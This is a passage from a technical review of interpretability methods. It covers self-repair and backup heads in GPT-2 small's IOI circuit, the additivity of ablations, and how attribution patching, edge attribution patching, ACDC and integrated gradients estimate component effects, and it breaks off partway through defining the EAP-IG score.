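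Because a typical head matters on few tokens, Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In every model family they tried, many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it ranged from almost no recovery on some tokens to better performance without the head on others. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

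#### Normalisation

Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although in some of these models no attention head or MLP comes after them to compensate. The only remaining suspect was the final layer normalisation. Let $S$ be its divisor in the intact run and $S'$ its divisor after the ablation. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

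The divisor is proportional to the length of the stream vector. A head that strongly promotes the right token often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector and makes $S'$ smaller than $S$. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

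For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, the rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda calculated this average after limiting each token's share to between 0% and 100%, and they regard it as a rough indication. The boost is also proportional to the quantity being measured, so the same 2% change adds only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.3.

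#### Anti-erasure

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified, which they call anti-erasure, is the weaker erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time. When they ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

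Different neurons compensate for a head on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Averaging scores over varied text would therefore give each of these neurons a low score, even if it mattered a good deal on the few prompts where it was active.

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers have a similar explanation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", it would lower the logit of "love". This usually helps the model, because simple copying is often wrong, but it does harm in IOI sentences, where the copied name is the right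 answer.

To test how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, they deleted everything else the head does and compared the model's predictions with those after deleting the head's direct contribution entirely. Keeping only copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

The rule also explains some self-repair on IOI. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total rise.

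When the name movers write a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backups attend to it less and so copy it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both responses. Both reversals help the output recover, but only the backups do this by copying the correct name.

McDougall and colleagues took the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's logit and removed it from the later heads' queries. Most backup heads hardly changed, so some signal other than the prediction of "Mary" apparently suppresses them.

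Negative heads can also substitute for each other. If an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the name it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted at head 11.10, which then suppresses that name more. Redundancy can therefore hide components that hurt an answer as well as those that help.

### Removing the name movers and backups together

Direct contributions describe how work is redistributed among components, but testing additivity requires removing components together. Gong and colleagues did this with zero ablation on IOI prompts where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

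| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects within each group are nearly additive. Almost all of the discrepancy comes from the interaction between the groups, which is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$. Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 after they have been removed. Random sets of the same size were approximately additive, so the interaction is not just a result of removing eleven heads.

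The backups are only part of the story, though. The model keeps a logit difference of 1.27 after losing all eleven heads, about half of what it started with. The direct contributions also show that many other heads respond:

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
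| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The rest of the model made up for 2.27 of the lost 2.52, and the documented backup heads supplied slightly less than half of that 2.27. The other 133 heads include the two negative name movers, and weaker suppression by those two probably explains much of the 133 heads' share. That would fit the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different prompts and ablations.

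Gong and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the backups' response to losing the name movers. To block this response, they removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the backups altogether instead lowered it by 1.02, so the remaining 0.45 comes from output the backups already produced in the intact model. Some of the backup group's output was therefore present all along and became more important after the removal, as in toy example A, and some appeared only after the removal, as in toy example B.

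Normalisation explains little of this response. When Gong and colleagues fixed every normalisation divisor at its intact value, the backups' effects still grew about 81% as much as when the divisors could change.

The original list of backups came from a name-mover knockout, which could make the result circular, so Gong and colleagues made a second list using only the intact model. They found five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little directly. Three were on the original list, and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. With the name movers removed, holding these five at their intact values caused a drop of 0.51, compared with 0.13 for other heads from the same layers with similar effects in the intact model.

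### Which heads interact

Group totals can hide large differences between heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head separately, again with three-name sentences as the corrupted prompts. The most striking case is name mover 9.9, which has the largest denoising score of any head (2.575) but ranks only twelfth by noising score (0.294). Its INT is therefore −2.281, and noising captures about a ninth of what the head can supply by itself.

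The four backups that behave like name movers show the same pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th in denoising but between 15th and 128th in noising. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02 for three of the four backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10). If the name movers were masking the effects of these three, patching should have increased those effects, so something else in the model must reduce their scores. Copy suppression is one candidate, because removing any head that promotes the name also gives the negative heads less to suppress.

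Other heads on the list depend on the name movers. The effect of 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are patched, although its INT of −0.07 is too small to single it out. The effects of 10.6 and 11.9 grow by 0.10 and 0.07. The effect of 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so this head is already active in the intact model, where it works against the right answer, and it helps once the name movers are patched. Ranking heads by absolute score would pick out 11.2 but misidentify its role.

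The largest change is in head 10.7, a negative name mover that nobody calls a backup. Its effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of 1.52, which is about six times the change in head 10.2.

Many pairs of heads in this circuit also do not substitute for each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head that feeds it have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected for heads that act in sequence. Negative interactions also outweigh positive ones across the whole model, where patching all 144 heads reduces performance less than patching the 26-head circuit. The evidence for substitution is concentrated near the output, where several heads can write the same name.

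### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the usual account of this evidence. They argue that the components which appear to compensate for an ablated component were already coupled to it, and respond in proportion to its signal whether or not it is ablated. An ablation gives only one point on this relationship, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when the signal disappears from one that changes gradually with the signal.

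They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judged whether statements were true or false. Every statement $x$ had a partner $x'$ that differed only in the asserted fact, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If $a(x)$ is a core neuron's normal activation and $a(x')$ is its activation on the partner, they set it to

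$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a(x').$$

At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it carries the opposite signal. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. For example, setting the activation to zero gives a dose that depends on the pair of statements.

At each dose, they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ by giving it the value it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the same dose, and recording how much the correct verdict lost. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contributions were close to straight lines:

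$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight, and they call a component with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio is weak evidence about models in general, because they selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Slope size also correlated with how well the later component's input weights matched the core's output, which supports the claim that the coupling exists before any intervention.

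#### The same test on IOI

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of IOI sentences with the two names swapped. Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. One was 10.0, which Wang and colleagues classed as a primary name mover, so the distinction between primary and backup heads is not sharp. Another was 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a backup although it is not one of the original eight. It is also one of the two new heads that Gong and colleagues found in the intact model.

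The slopes can be compared with the changes in effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured after patching all three name movers.

| Head | Role | Change in effect after patching the name movers | Slope $\gamma$ when varying 9.6 and 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012 (not significant) |
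| 11.9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | at most 0.02 in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup | at most 0.02 in size | −0.004 (not significant) |

The two experiments used different prompts and interventions, but in both, the same three heads responded most and head 10.1 barely responded. The negative head had the largest response in each. Much of the apparent backup on this task is therefore a reduction in that head's negative contribution.

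#### What remains of the backup account

Results from Gong and colleagues support the strong case against a sudden switch. When they scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average effect of removing a single backup rose in an almost exactly straight line, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

But a gradual response is compatible with substitution. In example B, if an experimenter sets $a$ to values between 0 and 1 on the clean prompt, the backup contributes $1 - a$, while an eraser, with $b = -a$, contributes $-a$. Both lines have a slope of −1, and both components would count as counterweights. But when the primary is removed ($a = 0$), the backup contributes 1 and the eraser contributes nothing. Telling them apart therefore requires the intercept, $\text{own}_r$, as well as the slope.

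In the true-or-false task, the intercepts suggest opposition rather than substitution. Ahmad and colleagues present one well-fitted neuron from each model as an example, and all four have negative intercepts. Even when the core's output is neutral between the two verdicts, these neurons still push against the correct one. They push less strongly than before, but they do not replace what the core supplied. On IOI, by contrast, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive effects for heads 10.2 and 11.2 after patching the name movers, so these heads help to produce the right answer in the name movers' absence.

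The statistical evidence is weaker for the exact form of the rule than for a gradual response. The intermediate doses lie between those used to fit the lines, and a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the responses at those doses better than the lines did. The IOI test includes only ten heads, and leaving out the measurements at the normal dose changes which of them pass. Two reachable heads then fail, and head 8.10 passes even though it comes before the core and cannot respond to it.

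The dispute matters for additive scores mainly because it affects how easy the component is to find. Moving the core from its normal dose to the neutral one changes a component's contribution by $-\gamma_r$. Apart from the details of how the experimenter patches $r$, this is an interaction in the sense used for pairs of components. A counterweight therefore makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, whether it was opposing the core all along or was a dormant backup. Strong opposition in the intact model gives a large negative score, which a method that ranks by absolute size can pick up, while a dormant backup has no such score.

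### Why substitutes might exist

A substitute seems to waste parameters if the model never loses a component in normal use. Dropout can't fully explain why models have substitutes, since Chinchilla was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally damage a component, which would favor models that can work without it.

Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea of iterative inference, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream. Several heads could then be capable of the same task. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the task is done, which keeps the later ones inactive. If an experimenter removes the early head, a later head does the task instead. In support, they report that the backup name movers also copy names on some ordinary text, without any ablation. The backups also begin copying names on IOI when they receive the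 residual stream that the name movers normally read.

The hypothesis does not cover every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda note that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, perhaps because they are needed on nearly every prompt and the model has heads dedicated to these tasks. This observation fits the negative interactions in the early part of the IOI circuit. If the pattern holds more widely, additive scores should be most misleading for components that write an answer and less so for those that prepare the information.

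Rushing and Nanda also give a reason not to worry too much about self-repair. Circuit discovery has to decide whether a component matters, not exactly how much, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Since self-repair is usually incomplete, an important component should still stand out after losing part of its score. Head 9.9, for example, falls from first to twelfth but would still make a 26-head circuit. The argument applies better to primaries than to backups. One of the backups that behave like name movers ranks 128th out of 144 by its noising score, so no reasonable cut-off would include it.

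## Attribution patching: one gradient for every component

Exact noising scores, like those of head 9.9 and the backups, require one patched run per head for every prompt pair. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates them from a gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes. It scores every component at once, using three passes through the model.

### From a patch to a slope

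Take one component, with activation $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one. If the later components recompute as usual, the output measure in the clean run is a function $m$ of this activation. A Taylor expansion gives its value at $a'$ in terms of its behaviour at $a$:

$$m(a') = m(a) + (a'-a)^\top \nabla m(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a) + \dots$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The effect of the patch is $m(a) - m(a')$. AtP keeps the gradient term and drops everything after it, which leaves the score

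$$s = (a - a')^\top\, \nabla m(a).$$

If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 1.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 3, its score is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. A head's output is a vector, so the researcher multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and adds up the products. The denoising version uses the same change in activation but takes the gradient in the corrupted run.

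The score is exact if $m$ is linear between the two activations, but it can be far off if the slope changes. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, with weight $\sigma(x)$ on the first, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x$ is the difference between the two match scores. A patch that moves $x$ from 6 to −6 lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.002. But the slope at $x = 6$ is only about 0.0025, so a first-order estimate predicts a fall of 0.03. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the score is small wherever the clean gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters, and gives this weakness as the reason for EAP-IG, which averages gradients at points between the two prompts.

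### Why one backward pass is enough

AtP gets the gradients from backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training. Backpropagation starts at the output measure and works back through the layers. At each component, it uses the chain rule to combine the gradients it has already computed for the later components that take that component's output as input. When it reaches the first layer, it has the gradient of the measure with respect to every activation in the model. Training uses these gradients only to compute the gradients of the weights, but AtP stores them.

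A researcher therefore runs the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, saves the activations from both, and makes one backward pass from the clean output. Each score is a dot product of saved numbers. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes, however many components the model has. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), calculated the reduction in computation for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

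The score of an attention layer's combined output is also exactly the sum of its heads' scores, because the formula is linear in the change in activation. Nanda points out that scores don't add up this way across layers. The score of a head in layer 7 already includes the effect it has through a head in layer 8, so adding the two scores counts that effect twice. Even within a layer, the sum can differ from the true joint effect if two of the heads are substitutes.

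### Edges and the final cut

Nanda also sketched a version for the connections between components, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built a circuit discovery method on it, edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $o_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt, $o_u'$ its output on the corrupted one, and $x_v$ the input of a later component $v$. The score of the edge between them is

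$$s(u \to v) = (o_u - o_u')^\top\, \nabla_{x_v} m.$$

The gradient with respect to $x_v$ measures only effects that pass through $v$, so the score estimates the effect of corrupting $u$'s output for $v$ alone, while every other component still receives the clean version. A head counts as three destinations because its queries, keys and values can each receive a different input. The vectors all have the width of the residual stream, so a matrix multiplication scores every pair of components. By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving a component add up to the component's own score.

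Syed and colleagues turn the ranking into a circuit by taking the absolute value of each score, averaging over prompt pairs, and keeping the $k$ edges that score highest. A researcher can instead keep every edge that scores above a threshold, so the circuit's size can vary from task to task. Using absolute values keeps edges that work against the right answer, such as those from the negative name movers.

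The output measure must have a nonzero gradient in the clean run. This rules out Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence between the patched and clean outputs is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the clean run is at a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every score zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using task measures such as the logit difference.

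### The scores in examples A and B

In example A, the output is $y = a + b - ab$, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$. On the clean prompt, $b = 1$, so the gradient is zero. The output is already at its maximum, and changing $a$ alone does not affect it. The same holds for $b$.

In example B, the output is $y = a + b$ with $b = u(1-a)$. The primary $a$ affects the output directly with slope +1 and indirectly through the backup with slope $-u$, which is −1 on the clean prompt. These slopes cancel, so the primary's score is zero. The backup has a gradient of 1, but its activation is 0 on both prompts, so its score is also zero.

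| Component | Change in activation | Clean gradient | Clean score | Corrupted gradient | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ in example A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ in example B | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ in example B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Scores computed from the clean run are all 0, so a researcher would discard both components in both examples. In example A, the corrupted run gives each component a score of 1. Both therefore rank highly, but their scores sum to 2, while changing both components raises the output only from 0 to 1. In example B, the scores from the corrupted run sum to the right total but still miss the backup.

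Each of these numbers equals the exact effect of patching that component alone in that direction, with no error from the gradient approximation, because the output in these examples changes linearly with each component when the others are held fixed. If the backup restores only a fraction $r$ of the output, the primary's clean gradient is $1 - r$, which is also its exact effect.

Scoring edges helps in example B. The primary's edge to the output scores +1 and its edge to the backup scores −1, so the two effects no longer cancel and both edges rank highly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes turning edge scores into component scores by summing the absolute scores of all the edges that meet at a component. This gives 2 for the primary and 1 for the backup. But a circuit made from the highest-scoring edges would not work. The edge that brings the prompt's information to the primary scores 0,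 because its effects through the primary's two outgoing edges cancel. The edge from the backup to the output also scores 0. In example A, all the edges score 0.

The terms that AtP drops separate the two kinds of error. For two components $i$ and $j$ that do not feed each other, let $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ be the changes from clean to corrupted activation. To second order, the effect of patching both is

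$$E(\{i,j\}) \approx s_i + s_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_j^\top H_{jj}\,\delta_j - \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

The terms with $H_{ii}$ and $H_{jj}$ correct the gradient's estimate for each component alone. The last term, which arises only when both components change, is the leading part of their interaction. In example A, both changes are −1, $H_{aa}$ and $H_{bb}$ are zero, and $H_{ab}$ is −1, so the last term contributes +1, the whole joint effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct AtP by estimating the single-component term with a second backward pass. They leave out the cross terms, so their correction would not change any score in example A.

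### Nanda's first results

Nanda tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, comparing AtP with exact denoising. The estimates were good for head outputs, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for most whole layers. They were bad for the full residual stream and the first MLP.

Layer normalisation explains much of attribution patching's error on the residual stream. Making a vector slightly longer or shorter does not change its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. If a patch replaces the whole stream with a vector pointing elsewhere, the estimate includes the effect of adding the new direction but not the effect of removing the old one. This matters less for a single head, which usually changes only a small part of the stream. Nanda suggests that the estimate is poor for the first MLP because GPT-2 small uses that layer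 as an extension of the token embedding. The layer's output would then take a separate value for each token, and there is little reason to expect a linear approximation to hold between those values.

The edge scores recovered some of the known IOI connections. Induction head 5.5 acted mainly on the S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition head 8.6 acted on the queries of the name movers. Name mover 9.9 also had strong edges to the queries of the negative name movers, as one would expect if those heads suppress the name 9.9 writes.

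Nanda thought that AtP might flag a head even when later heads fully compensate for its loss. The compensation depends on nonlinear steps in attention, so its slope at the starting point may not cancel the head's direct effect, even if the whole patch has no net effect. AtP would then detect the head only because its linear approximation is inaccurate, which requires the later heads' response to be strongly curved. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the name movers' signal in GPT-2 small, most of the later heads that responded did so almost linearly. With a response like that, the gradient is close to the exact patching effect and understates the head's role just as exact patching does.

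Nanda presented AtP as a way to find candidates for exact patching, and therefore considers a false negative much worse than a false positive.

### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an earlier method that uses exact patches. ACDC starts with the model's full graph and tests the edges one at a time. It patches an edge with its corrupted value, and if the output measure changes by less than a set tolerance, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. The edges left unpatched at the end form the circuit. This takes one forward pass per edge, and GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges.

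ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still absent, so it does not rely on additive scores. In example A, it would remove $a$ without harming the output, then keep $b$ because removing both destroys the output. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only half of the mechanism, and the search order determines which half.

Syed and colleagues tested each method against circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks: IOI, the year task, and a task in which a small attention-only model completes a Python function's documentation. For every circuit size, they counted how many of the hand-found edges each method recovered and how many other edges it included. With all sizes taken together, EAP did best on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third.

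On the documentation task, however, EAP agreed only weakly with exact patching, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took as a sign that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. EAP did overestimate some outlying edges. When they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect levelled off, so the gradient at the clean value overestimated it. But the slope of 0.531 doesn't show that EAP overestimates edges in general. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Since the correlation is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, the standard deviations are almost equal, and the low slope mostly reflects scatter.

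EAP can estimate effects badly and still recover circuits well because recovery depends only on which edges score above the cutoff. Most edges score close to zero, so an estimate wrong by a factor of two still leaves an important edge well above the rest. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit scored beyond ±0.25.

The comparison also does not measure how closely a method matches exact patching. ACDC drops one of two substitutes, while the hand-found IOI circuit includes both name movers and their backups, so a method can score lower for leaving out edges that a faithful circuit does not need. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect too. Their results improved when they ran EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. ACDC can then remove edges that EAP overrated, but it cannot restore edges that EAP discarded.

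In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the top 15 components with 15 heads from the circuit found by hand. They also ran CD-T, a gradient-free method that traces how much each component contributes to the prediction.

| Method | Faithfulness, rest patched | Faithfulness, rest set to zero | Hand-found heads recovered | Time |
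|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% | 66 s |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% | 3,322 s |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% | 25 s |

ACDC's scores are unfairly low because Seth and colleagues fixed the number of components in its circuit, which normally varies. The 50-fold difference in time is more informative. CD-T found a faithful circuit with none of the hand-found heads among its top components, 12 of which were MLPs, so overlap with those heads may be a poor way to judge a circuit.

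### How large the gradient errors are

Zhang and Wang later tested more models, comparing AtP with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The table gives six of the 14 results, with and without their second-order correction.

| Model and task | AtP error | Error after correction |
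|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% |

Errors were largest for factual recall, where the correction helped little. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the patch moved activations so far that the correction overshot, but splitting the path into five steps reduced the error to 18.0%. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear operations later in the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that caused the error.

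AtP's rankings were more accurate than its effect estimates, which supports the explanation for EAP's success. On IOI in GPT-2 small, AtP found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. It can still badly misrank individual heads. Zhang and Wang report that head 4.11, a previous-token head, ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by AtP, because AtP underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

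AtP can approximate exact patching well in one model and poorly in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied AtP to two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between AtP and exact patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. In π0.5, AtP predicted the largest positive effect for changes to words about direction, but exact patching found a negative effect for those changes.

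Researchers can reduce these errors without patching everything. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. They measured some effects exactly on a few prompts and used the average error to correct the scores on other prompts. For factual recall, this correction lowered the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On IOI, it raised the error by 52% in one of the two models, probably because they had not chosen the measured cases at random.

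All of these corrections are meant to better estimate the exact effect of patching one component, but Zhang and colleagues note that accurate estimates of individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

### Tests where components are redundant

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with single and joint ablations in small transformers trained from scratch to either reverse or sort a sequence of integers. Each model had four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer, for 20 components in all. They trained on sequences of three to seven integers, and Ye tested them on eight to eleven, so the ablations measured what each component adds to performance on longer sequences.

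Ye ranked the components by the size of their gradients and by how much accuracy fell when each was mean-ablated. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, where it fell to −0.18 in one of the ten models. "Gradient Bloats" are components whose gradient rank is much higher than their ablation rank, and "Hidden Heroes" are the opposite. In the sorting models, Bloats were most common in the second layer and Heroes in the last.

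These correlations are weak evidence about attribution patching, because Ye did not compute AtP scores. Ye used the size of the gradient of the training loss with respect to a component's weights, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those weights. Unlike AtP scores, this measure has no sign and does not use a corrupted prompt or a change in activation.

The ablations test additivity more directly. In the sorting models, removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops. Ye counts 35 Bloat heads across the ten models, or 3.5 per model, so the sum would be about 11 points and the joint drop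 roughly four times as large. The joint drop also varied widely, from 10 points in one model to 73 in another.

Some of that excess may come from the scale, because Ye counted a sequence as correct only if every integer was right. A model can lose much of its margin on each integer without making a mistake, then fail on most sequences when it loses a little more.

The joint ablations also complicate the claim that gradients overrate the Bloats. In the sorting models, removing the top two Bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, while removing the top two Heroes lowered it by 13.9, though both effects varied widely between models. As a group, the Bloats mattered more than the Heroes, as their gradients suggested, and the single ablations were misleading. Ye has therefore shown that small trained transformers can contain components that look dispensable when removed one at a time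 but greatly reduce accuracy when removed together. These results don't show how common such groups are in language models.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a more natural task: closing brackets in code. They wanted to know why seven language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, make mistakes on it. They report that here, too, EAP and similar approximations did not give reasonably faithful circuits in early trials, so they used exact activation patching on the attention heads instead. They mention this in only one sentence of an appendix, without figures, so it is unclear whether the gradients were inaccurate or the effects were not additive.

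Redundancy may have played a part. Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads in Pythia-6.9B, and amplifying either set raised accuracy on the hardest version of the task from 83% to about 100%. Either set is therefore enough when amplified, but testing whether one takes over from the other would have required removing the sets separately and together.

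## Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

Attribution patching takes the gradient at a single point, so it gives a component a score near zero if the output has levelled off there. Researchers had already met this problem when using gradients to find which input features, such as pixels, determine a network's prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved it by averaging the gradient along a path, a method they call integrated gradients. EAP-IG applies the same idea to the edges of a circuit.

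### Averaging along a path

Their example of the problem is $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline $x'$ to compare with the input $x$, usually something neutral such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and multiplies each feature's total change by its average gradient on the way:

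$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and $x$ changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

This is no accident. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at a rate of $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from one end to the other gives

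$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a full accounting of the change in the function's value, with each score covering one part. This property is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when a researcher damages both. The attribution axiom constrains only the sum of the scores, so scores can satisfy it and still wrongly predict the effect of changing a single feature.

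It also leaves open how to divide the total. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight path gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is always the smaller. Another method changes the features one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods in advance, so choosing the straight line still rests on assumptions.

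### The EAP-IG score

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that EAP has almost the same formula as an older way of scoring input tokens, and that integrated gradients had already improved on the older method. Their EAP-IG keeps EAP's change in activation and replaces the clean gradient with an average. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, that is, the vectors that enter the first layer. With $N$ steps, and with the sign that makes helpful edges positive, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

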